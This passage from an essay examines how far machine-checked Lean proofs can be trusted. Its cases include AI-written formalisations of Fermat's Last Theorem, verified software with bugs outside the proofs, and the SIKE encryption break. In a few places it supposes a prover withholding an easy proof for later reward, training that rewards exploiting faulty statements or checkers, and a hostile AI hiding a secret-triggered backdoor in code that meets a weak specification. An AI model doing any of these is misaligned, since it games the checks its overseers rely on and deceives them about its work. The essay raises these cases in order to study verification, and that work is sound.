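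In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Jason Rute called for *challenge files*, agreed Lean statements of open problems that anyone claiming a solution would have to prove. He acknowledged that a challenge file could itself misstate the problem. Still, many people can check the file in advance, and they don't have to repeat the check for each new claim. Elliot Glazer thought that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had already been thoroughly checked in this way.

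Timothy Chow pointed out in that discussion that the formal statement of a famous conjecture is relatively easy to check, because everyone knows the conjecture. It is much harder for an average referee to tell whether a Lean theorem matches some lemma in the middle of a preprint, even when the author is honest and helpful. Most of the mathematics that AI systems will formalise is of this second kind.

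### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as easy to check as a reader could hope for. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so there is no subtraction or division to get wrong. The main thing to check is that the formal version requires a, b and c to be positive, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ for every n above 0.

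In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Nanoda also checked the proof.

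Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that the only mathematics or Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote everything else, including the statements of 29,511 intermediate theorems.

A reader who only wants to know whether Fermat was right can ignore all 29,511. If the agents had misdefined a "modular form", one of the central objects in the proof, they would most likely have got stuck, because the theorems they needed would have been false or useless. If they had reached the goal anyway, the result would still have been a valid proof of it, however odd the concepts it used. So the reader has to trust only the checkers and a single line of Lean.

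Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem from the proof also has to check what that theorem states. Buzzard told Anthropic that the work shows such AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. But according to Anthropic's timeline, the deep theorems in the proof, including those of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, appear only in the special cases that the argument needs. A mathematician who imports "Mazur's theorem" from these files may get a weaker theorem than the name suggests, and can find out only by reading the statement and the definitions it uses.

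### Class field theory in 1.2 million lines

The other long formalisation of 2026 began with another Erdős question: how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, no faster than n raised to the power 1 + C/log log n for some constant C. ChatGPT disproved this on 20 May 2026, as Buzzard describes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

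The disproof depends on a deep theorem in number theory from the 1960s. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a Lean version of the argument. He and a colleague read it and found that it proved only that *if* the deep theorem holds, Erdős's conjecture is false. That is a respectable result, but the theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory. This theory describes an important family of extensions of a number system using only the arithmetic inside that system. In 2025, Buzzard had thought that formalising it was a fantasy.

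On 26 June Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib's 2.3 million lines had taken nine years. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox and found that it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory.

How much a reader has to judge depends on which result they want. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a statement about points and distances, and is almost as easy to read as Fermat's Last Theorem, but it has more than one formal version. One says that no constant C works. A stronger one says that the number of pairs can reach n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Both are named as disproofs of the conjecture.

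A reader who wants to cite Sol's class field theory has a much bigger job. Its theorems concern objects that are themselves built from other definitions, and a mistake in any layer changes what the theorems mean. Suppose, for illustration, that each new definition has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a mistake that matters. A theorem that rests on five new definitions then has about a 5% chance of being misstated, and one that rests on 50 has a chance of

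1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The kernel's verdict is equally firm in both cases.

Definitions that many people already use are much safer, because a wrong one would have caused trouble by now. In July a colleague, Akhil, told Buzzard that Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument and asked for Lean instead. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Anthropic's model Fable. After scanning it for malicious code, he took less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled, that the theorem stated that a counterexample exists, and that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib. He could trust Mathlib's definition of a Hopf algebra, so he didn't have to examine it again.

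This shortcut works only where Mathlib has the definitions. During the discussion of Problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity, so anyone who wanted to state the conjecture would have had to define both first.

### Navier–Stokes

Another of the Clay problems asks whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations must always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution. The next day, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported that OpenAI had fully formalised its results in Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had described related work with Levent Alpöge. They published three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth, about a variant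 of the equations with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

A reader of the blog asked how confident anyone could be from the Lean certificate alone. After talking to better-informed people, the reader later reported that a wrongly coded problem statement was a likelier danger than a bug in Lean, but that somebody had "presumably" checked the statement carefully. Neither the post nor the comments name anyone who had.

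If a formal statement of the prize problem asked only for a smooth flow that blows up, and omitted the requirement of finite energy, a prover could satisfy it in a few lines. For example, suppose an infinite expanse of fluid moves as a single block, with speed 1/(1 − t) at time t. Every part moves identically, so there is no friction, and a steady fall in pressure along the direction of motion provides the acceleration. This flow satisfies the equations and is smooth until t = 1, when its speed becomes infinite. It doesn't solve the prize problem, because an infinite moving block has infinite energy. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's statement has this particular fault.

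Computational Complexity also notes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that others can follow. This makes the statement harder to check. People could compare the Lean text of Fermat's Last Theorem with a sentence that had been familiar for centuries, but when the Lean file comes first, there may be no independent account of the result. For Problem 728, Sothanaphan produced the ordinary-language version by translating the Lean proof.

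### Auditing a proof

In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams complained that large formalisations had received almost no independent scrutiny. He proposed that an expert systematically audit each one, without assuming that the team was competent or acting in good faith.

His example was the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by the pyramid stacking that grocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. After five years of work, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then led Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof. It finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work and produced roughly half a million lines of proof script.

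Adams recommended against reading those lines. To show why, he printed an extract from Flyspeck that he had secretly altered so that HOL Light would accept a false theorem, and challenged readers to find the trick. His audit instead exports the proof, replays it in a second, simpler system, and examines only what that system holds at the end: the axioms, the display settings, the final theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on. It checks the display settings because some systems can print a formula misleadingly.

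He carried out part of such an audit on Flyspeck's main text. The second system reported no new axioms and the same final theorem. Then he had to work out what the theorem meant. It does not mention density. It says that for every packing of spheres of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of sphere centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

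Dividing by r³ gives π/√18, or about 74%, plus an error of c/r that vanishes as r grows. So the statement is right, provided that "packing" is defined correctly. Adams looked up the definition, which requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart, the correct condition for spheres of radius 1 not to overlap.

The difficulty of the theorem depends on that single digit. If the definition had used 3, the spheres could have had radius 1.5 without overlapping. Comparing volumes would then show that the number of centres is at most about r³/1.5³, or 0.30r³, comfortably below the 0.74r³ in the theorem. A 400-year-old problem would have become an easy exercise, but the theorem's name and final formula would have stayed the same.

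Adams did not finish his audit. He still had to check the definitions of distance, ball and several other terms, and he had set aside the theorem's three large assumptions, which other parts of Flyspeck establish. He also admitted that he had contributed to the project, so the audit was not independent.

One of his concerns applies directly to the Fermat proof. Flyspeck ran in about 600 separate sessions, and an auditor has to make sure that the pieces fit together. The platform that Claude's agents used checks each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems its proof relies on are true. If two theorems each relied on the other, the platform could mark both as proved when neither was. Shortly after the platform declared Fermat's Last Theorem proved, one of the agents warned the team about this limitation. The agent described a recheck that would recompile everything outside the platform,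 match every proof to its posted statement, and confirm that there are no circular dependencies among the theorems.

In 2012, Lawrence Paulson argued that errors in formal statements are a greater concern than bugs in proof checkers. He wrote in a thread Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or "proofs of irrelevant properties". Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support his view. Kumar and the others who found faults in kernels were looking for them and reported them, and no mathematician's theorem is known to have been invalidated as a result. But DeepSeek's PutnamBench score fell because of two bad statements.

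Adams replied to Paulson at the time that this might not last. He predicted that once companies started paying contractors for proofs, some contractors would exploit flaws in the checkers. Training that rewards a prover for every accepted proof can encourage the same behaviour. But it rewards exploiting a faulty statement just as much as exploiting a fault in the kernel, and faulty statements are far more common.

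### Letting an AI check the statement

Reading statements is slow, so people may want to have an AI do it too. The Fermat project offers some evidence of how that works. Before Claude's agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones early. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement, corrected it, and completed the branch of the proof that contained it in under three hours.

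The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, after another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, a reviewer found that it had approved another false claim. Its mistake was similar to assuming that two times on a 12-hour clock must be the same if doubling them gives the same result. Doubling either 3 or 9 gives 6.

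Both errors were found because the statements were false, and a false statement has a counterexample that someone can find and a kernel can check. Even if every reviewer had missed the errors, the agents could not have proved the statements without a fault in the checker. The formal statement of Problem 124, however, was true, so no search for counterexamples would have exposed the error in it.

AI can still help with statements that are true but too weak, and some of that help requires no trust in the AI:

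| What the AI provides | Can a kernel check it? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to the statement | Yes | Whether the idea is wrong or only the wording |
| A proof that two formal statements are equivalent | Yes | Whether either of them is right |
| Proofs that a definition gives the expected results in familiar cases | Yes | Whether those cases are enough |
| A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem | Yes | Whether the problem was easy or the statement is wrong |
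| An opinion that the statement matches the original question | No | Whether to believe it |

People discovered that Erdős had left something out of Problem 124 only when an AI quickly found a short proof. No human had noticed the omission in 28 years. Running a strong prover on a new statement is therefore a good test of the statement, provided the prover uses its full ability and people examine the result with suspicion. If a prover withheld an easy proof until the statement became official, the flawed statement would pass the test and the prover would collect the reward later.

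Equivalence proofs are the most useful check for an important theorem. Two people could formalise the same question independently, and an AI could try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If it succeeds, any mistake must be one that both people made. But if both had worked from Erdős's 1997 papers, they would have agreed on the easy version of Problem 124.

The option in the last row of the table saves the most work, but it gives up what made the proof checker attractive. The safety argument began from the observation that a machine-checked proof cannot mislead its reader the way an essay can. An AI's explanation of why a Lean statement captures what someone meant is an essay. The explanation may well be right, and a model reviewing definitions in an unfamiliar field may do better than a tired referee. But premise 1 is that *people* fixed the statement and understood it, so that the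 prover's goals would not matter. If people accept the statement on an AI's word, they need a reason to trust that AI, and having a second AI review the first helps only to the extent that the two don't make the same mistakes.

Bloom had to review AI-written statements of only 17 problems for Epoch's benchmark. Anthropic hopes that AI will formalise large parts of the mathematical literature, and the Fermat proof alone contains 29,511 theorem statements.

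## A compression program proved correct in Lean: bugs outside the proof

A theorem about prime numbers only has to match what mathematicians mean by a prime, but a theorem about a program is useful only if it also holds when a real computer runs the program. To prove anything about a program, people have to describe both the program and its intended behaviour in formal language, and the kernel cannot check either description against a real computer.

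### Specifying a sorted list

Suppose you specify a sorting program by requiring only that no number in its output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and Lean would accept a very short proof that it does.

You could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns only zeros would still pass. You could also require every number in the input to appear in the output. Given 3, 3, 1, a program could still return 1, 1, 3, which has the right length, is in order and contains both a 1 and a 3. The specification is right once it requires each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input, because only one output then satisfies it for any given list.

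Even this specification doesn't limit how long the program takes or how much memory it uses. In most programming languages, it also wouldn't rule out the program deleting your files while it sorts. Some specifications require only that the output be correct *if* the program finishes, so a program that never finishes satisfies them.

### The theorem about lean-zip

Many programs use zlib, a C library, to compress data. In *Lean*, a talk in March 2026, de Moura (2026) announced that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib to Lean, passed its tests and then proved the code correct for "every possible input." According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO built the Lean version, called lean-zip, with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April.

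One of the main theorems, slightly simplified, is

decompress(compress(data)) = data, if data is smaller than 1 gigabyte.

So "every possible input" means every input below a gigabyte. That is still far more inputs than anyone could test, since there are about 4.3 billion different four-byte files alone.

Besides leaving out very large files, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program makes files smaller. It would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip has other proofs about DEFLATE, the format zlib uses, but DEFLATE permits uncompressed blocks. This hardly matters in practice, because anyone who runs the program can see whether the files get smaller.

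More importantly, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker would send a file that no ordinary compressor would produce, and the theorem does not specify what the decompressor does with such a file. June slides from Lean (2026) show a later version in which whoever calls the decompressor sets a maximum output size. Programmers use such limits to protect against small files that expand to an enormous size.

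### What 105 million test runs found

In April a blogger tested the program by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of altered or unusual inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip with the theorems and documentation removed, because an agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early.

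The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including the code that unpacks archives. It also made 48 files modelled on known flaws in zlib. Four inputs caused crashes in 105,823,818 runs, and the agent found two bugs.

The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads zip archives. An archive lists the size of each item inside it. lean-zip used this size without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory, so it crashed on a 156-byte archive that listed an item of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file. An attacker could use the bug for a *denial of service*, which stops a program from working but does not take it over. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, whose source file contains no theorems.

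The second bug was in Lean's runtime, where Selsam later found the faulty memory counter. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the total wraps round to a small number, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of overflow to take control of a program. When the post appeared, every version of Lean had the bug, and a fix was awaiting approval.

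In lean-zip, one missing check led to both bugs. The archive reader passed the claimed size straight to the runtime, which ran out of memory if the size was very large and miscalculated if it was larger still. A short specification requiring the reader never to request more bytes than the file contains would have exposed the mistake and protected lean-zip from both bugs, although the fault in the runtime would have remained for other programs.

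The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The post calls this the remarkable result and credits verification. Lean itself probably deserves some of the credit, because it prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, praised Lean's type system for this reason in its own assessment. The round-trip theorem rules out a different kind of error, in which the program runs normally but returns the wrong data.

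The post compares lean-zip with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved much of it correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

### Did Lean prove the program correct?

A defender of lean-zip can reply that no proved statement was false. The round-trip theorem was true before anyone found the bugs, and it will still be true, with the same wording, after the developers fix them. The blog post acknowledges this and describes both bugs as outside what the proofs cover, so its title somewhat overstates its findings.

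However, people who install a compression program get the archive reader and the runtime along with the verified code, and a crash is just as inconvenient whichever part causes it. If someone tells them that the program has been proved correct in Lean, they will reasonably assume that the proof covers all of it. The defence works for the theorem, but it doesn't justify describing the whole program as proved correct.

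The runtime fault also shows how a formal model can differ from the thing it describes. In Lean's logic, a byte array can have any length and memory never runs out. The theorem is about a function in that logic, but the compiled program runs on a real machine, which limits both array size and memory. Similarly, proofs about lean-zip don't apply to zlib, the C version that people already use. If an AI simplifies a program while translating it, a proof about the translation may miss exactly the bugs in the parts that were simplified. Running both versions on the same inputs can reveal some of the differences.

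A more thorough remedy is to prove theorems about the machine code, as the developers of Milawa and Candle did for their proof checkers. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues did this for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app (*AlphaProof Code*). Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million of these deal with the encryption protocol and 5.3 million with the individual machine instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

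People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the whole process took four weeks. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved the altered version insecure. This is a sensible way to test a specification, since the buggy code would have satisfied one that was too weak, but two bugs make a small test.

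The processor also has to match its formal description. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row, which no instruction is supposed to cause.

### The libcrux dispute

The lean-zip case was fairly easy to settle because everyone agreed on which parts had proofs. People disagreed about this in a dispute over libcrux, an encryption library written in the programming language Rust. The company Cryspen develops libcrux and verifies parts of it with a proof assistant called F*.

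On 5 February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. A week later, Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He traced one recent bug to a fallback routine he had written for certain processors, and another to an unverified wrapper around older code. He described libcrux as young and said its documentation listed what Cryspen had proved about each module.

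Bhargavan also drew on nine years' experience with an earlier library, HACL*. It contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified sources, along with 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs users found were in the unverified C. But the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

Symbolic Software replied with three errors in material that Cryspen had listed as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", starts with the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM squeezes numbers into *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, a program should multiply it by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. A common way to round is to add half the divisor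 before dividing and then drop the remainder. For d = 4 the divisor is 16, so expanding 1 gives

(3,329 + 8)/16 → 208.

The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and is correct for the reverse operation. That gives

(3,329 + 1,664)/16 → 312.

Similarly, 0 expanded to 104 when it should have stayed 0. Symbolic Software lists five values of *d* and claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for each. This slightly exaggerates, because for *d* = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

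The second error was that the specification for encryption left out a step converting numbers back to their ordinary form. ML-KEM converts lists of numbers into a form in which they are quicker to multiply, and has to convert the result back before adding it to anything in the ordinary form. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit.

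F*, a proof assistant, should have caught all three, but Cryspen's default settings made it accept the proofs in these modules without checking them, or without checking them fully. According to Symbolic Software, no automated test ever turned on the full check for the module containing the false lemma, although a status page listed that module as verified for correctness.

The two sides disagree less about the code than their tone suggests. In the first two cases, Symbolic Software itself found that the running Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong. *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi, later raised the total to 13 vulnerabilities. It places nine in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four in specifications and proofs. So Bhargavan's claim holds up as a claim about the code that computers run.

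Symbolic Software still has the stronger argument about verification. Correct code cannot satisfy an incorrect specification, so if Cryspen had run the proofs in full, they would have failed and someone would have had to find out why. The errors survived because the proofs that should have exposed them had never passed a full check, even though users saw "verified" on the status page.

The fourth error in Kobeissi's list, a wrong description of how a processor instruction multiplies numbers, is more worrying in principle. Other proofs assumed this description was correct, and a false assumption can make it possible to prove anything, as with the faulty axioms in DeepSeek's ProverBench.

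In February Symbolic Software (2026) reported two more flaws in Cryspen's digital signature code, and Cryspen fixed them in March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

### Running only software that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs of this kind, because it would let machines run only software proved to meet a human-written specification. It is a more ambitious use of machine-checked proofs than a mathematics-only system, because people will run the output. The theorem "this program meets this specification" may be true, and harmless in itself, while the program does damage that the specification doesn't cover.

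In his 2025 talk, Tegmark proposed that people use their most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs, instead of planning to deploy the networks directly. He calls this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where people describe what they want in plain English and hope that the code works. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

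This avoids proving anything about a neural network, which is far harder to reason about than ordinary code. The plan also requires the network's knowledge to fit into a program with a specification. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can write down, just as people can write programs and cats can't. That seems plausible for flying a rocket, but less so for recognising a tumour in a scan, where nobody can say formally what makes an answer correct.

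*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested how well AI models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Tegmark reports that they succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. Dafny hands much of the proof to an automatic solver, which may explain part of the difference. He also reports that success on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% figure seems to combine several models, because the paper's appendix gives 96.8% for all the models together and 89.2% for the best one.

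The appendix also reports a comparison in which the models received a plain-language description along with the formal specification. Their combined success rate barely changed in Dafny, from 87.3% to 86.6%, and fell in Rust from 46.8% to 37.8%.

Those scores are now more than a year old, and the libsignal proof suggests that writing proofs will not be the main obstacle for long. Newer tests are closer to real work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes one, Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete unfinished proofs in an existing Lean project without changing the specification.

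A success rate on such a benchmark measures how often a model met the specification it was given, but someone still has to write a specification for each real program. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that mistakes in the trusted part of a project weakened one of its theorems. The company recommends that people write that part by hand and use AI only for the proofs. Succinct also reports that Claude proved the stronger theorem that the original paper claimed, even though the weaker one would have been easier. DeepSeek's prover did the opposite when it was given a faulty statement, so developers can't count on a model to do what Claude did.

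Not everyone follows Succinct's advice. AI wrote the specifications for Verified Garbage (2026), an encryption library that runs on six types of processor, as well as its code and proofs. Its developers say they reviewed the specifications by hand, and that nobody needs to review the rest.

A hostile AI would make a weak specification more dangerous, because it could look for anything the specification did not forbid. If such a system had written lean-zip with the round-trip theorem as the only requirement, it could have produced a decompressor that worked on every ordinary file but did something different with a file carrying a secret mark. Tegmark's foundation is developing a tool for a related problem. According to his slides, it lists every unproved step and every axiom behind a result, with the reason for each. It would have exposed the unchecked proofs in libcrux, but it would not reveal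 a requirement missing from the specification.

### "Harmless to people" and narrower properties

The most common objection to the larger plan is that nobody can formally state "harmless to people". A specification would have to define harm and include a model of the world precise enough to predict the effects of each of the program's actions. A program that recommends a medicine may help one patient and kill another, depending on facts that aren't in its code. And a program that does nothing is harmless by most definitions, just as an empty list is sorted. To exclude it, people would have to specify how much good the program should do and how much risk is acceptable in return.

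Defenders can reply that theorems about the real world may rest on stated assumptions. An engineer, for example, proves that a bridge will hold if the steel is as strong as the manufacturer claims, and then tests the steel. This works well when people can list the assumptions and test each one. It is much harder when the program talks to people, because someone would have to state an assumption about how those people will respond to anything it might say.

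Many narrower properties are easy to state and worth having. "The program never writes outside its own memory" can be stated without defining harm, and enforcing it removes one of the most common ways for attackers to take over a computer. Apple verified new encryption code for a library used on more than 2.5 billion devices. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), this uncovered a missing step in an early version that could have caused wrong output in rare cases. Apple fixed the error before release, and ordinary testing would probably have missed it.

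Some proposals for AI have this narrower aim from the start. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer, showing that the answer follows a published rule. Their examples include calculating tax and checking whether a self-driving car obeyed its requirements. They treat choosing the right rule and checking that the system's input is genuine as separate problems.

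For an insulin pump, the rule "never deliver more than a set dose in an hour" is easy to state. A proof that the pump's software follows it would hold whoever wrote the software, even a hostile AI, as long as the hardware ran the program correctly. But a pump that never delivers any insulin also satisfies the rule, and the patient could die. To rule that out, the specification has to include how much insulin the patient needs, which requires a model of that patient's body and a sensor that reads their blood sugar correctly. The dose limit is still worth proving, because an overdose can kill too.

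## The break of the SIKE encryption scheme: true theorems with harmful uses

The 2022 break of SIKE gives a good reason to doubt the last premise of the safety argument, that a true theorem does no harm. The premise can look obvious because nobody runs a theorem in pure mathematics the way people run software, which can do damage. SIKE was an encryption scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers at KU Leuven, broke it with the help of a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for unrelated reasons. People, rather than AI, proved the theorem and devised the attack.

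### A theorem from 1997 and a scheme from 2011

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public search for *post-quantum* schemes that would withstand one. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains that NIST wanted schemes based on different mathematical problems, so that a single discovery could not break them all. In July 2022 it chose the scheme now called ML-KEM, which is based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Of the four others it kept for further study, only SIKE was based on *isogenies*, which are special maps from one elliptic curve to another.

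SIKE grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains it as a pair of walks through an enormous network of elliptic curves connected by isogenies. Two people start at the same curve, and each takes a secret walk and announces where it ended. Each then repeats their own walk from the other person's endpoint, and the two arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper knows the start and both endpoints, but even a fairly short walk ends somewhere that looks random, and nobody knew a fast way to work out the route.

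To repeat your walk from someone else's endpoint, you need a little more information than the endpoint itself, so each person also announces where their walk sends certain marked points on the starting curve. This extra information made the scheme breakable.

*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) uses the marked points to test guesses about part of a secret walk. For each guess, the program "glues" two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional surface and follows a chain of further surfaces. Very few of the surfaces it could reach split back into two curves, roughly 1 in 10¹²⁹ for the smallest version of SIKE proposed to NIST. Kani's theorem describes exactly when such a surface splits, and Castryck and Decru set up the calculation so that the last surface in the chain splits whenever the guess is right.

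The search is much easier if you can test part of the secret at a time. In that smallest version, the secret is a number with 137 digits in base 3, so there are about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities. If you can test one digit at a time, you need at most three tests per digit, or 411 in total. In the largest version, which has 239 digits, the program had to guess the first six together, with up to 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Those six digits took about 14 hours, and the other 233 took less than seven hours.

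Breaking the smallest version took 62 minutes on a single processor core, and other researchers soon reduced this to a few minutes. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the program took under five minutes to solve an easier puzzle, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it, and NIST eliminated it. According to Alagic and colleagues, attempts to repair it either failed or had weaknesses of their own. The attack doesn't work on many other isogeny schemes because they don't reveal the marked points. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as its second post-quantum scheme for agreeing on keys.

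### What a checker would have reported

Kani was surprised to hear of the attack. "Our problem had nothing to do with cryptography," he said in Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*.

A proof checker would have accepted the proof of Kani's theorem in 1997. If Castryck and Decru had formalised their 2022 claim that a correct guess always passes the test, the checker would have accepted that too. Neither check would have shown that the results could be used to break SIKE, one of NIST's candidates.

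Some of the attack did not need a proof. Castryck and Decru's first paper gave only informal arguments that wrong guesses would fail and that the method would stay fast for larger keys. Their best evidence was a program that recovered keys, which would have been enough for an attacker.

In 1997, Kani's theorem could not have been used to harm anyone, because nobody had built anything it could help to break. By 2011 somebody had proposed such a system, but the theorem had not changed. A proof checker would have given the same result in both years. Whether the theorem was dangerous depended on what people had built in the meantime, and even a bug-free program cannot test for that if it reads only the formula.

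If you also gave the program, say, a list of every encryption scheme in use and asked whether the theorem threatens any of them, it would have to discover the attack itself, which specialists had failed to do for 11 years. Kani recalls that one of SIKE's designers was surprised that anyone could learn about elliptic curves from more complicated "genus two" curves, which Kani and his colleagues had been doing since the 1980s.

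A theorem can also look more dangerous than it is. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also formalised the main claims in Lean. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new group of independent cryptographers, explains why the algorithm breaks nothing at present. It gains its advantage as a quantity called *n* grows, but ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 at every security level. Attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Lean can confirm that an algorithm is faster for large enough *n*, but someone still has to work out whether that matters for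 keys in use.

According to a footnote in CIRG's statement, other researchers recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to find slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems. This is closer to Kani's case. The hypothesis is about the minimum time any program needs to solve the hardest SAT problems, and it doesn't mention encryption.

### When the proof contains the secret

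A proof can reveal harmful information even when the theorem it proves does not. In the widely used RSA encryption scheme, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Everyone knows that this number is composite (not prime), so nobody learns anything from the theorem that it is. But a proof of the theorem can consist of the two primes, and anyone who learns them can read the user's messages.

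Take 8051 as a small example. One proof that it is composite is

8051 = 83 × 97.

This is a *constructive* proof, which shows that something exists by producing it. Anyone who receives the proof also receives the factors.

Another proof uses Fermat's theorem that if *n* is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves a remainder of 2274, so 8051 is not prime. This proof doesn't reveal either factor. A kernel would accept both proofs of the same statement, but only the first would help a code-breaker.

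A constructive proof that SIKE keys can be recovered quickly would contain a method for recovering them and a guarantee that it works. An AI system could therefore provide a code-breaking program while doing exactly what its developers intended, which was to prove a theorem.

### Finding a factor in seven questions

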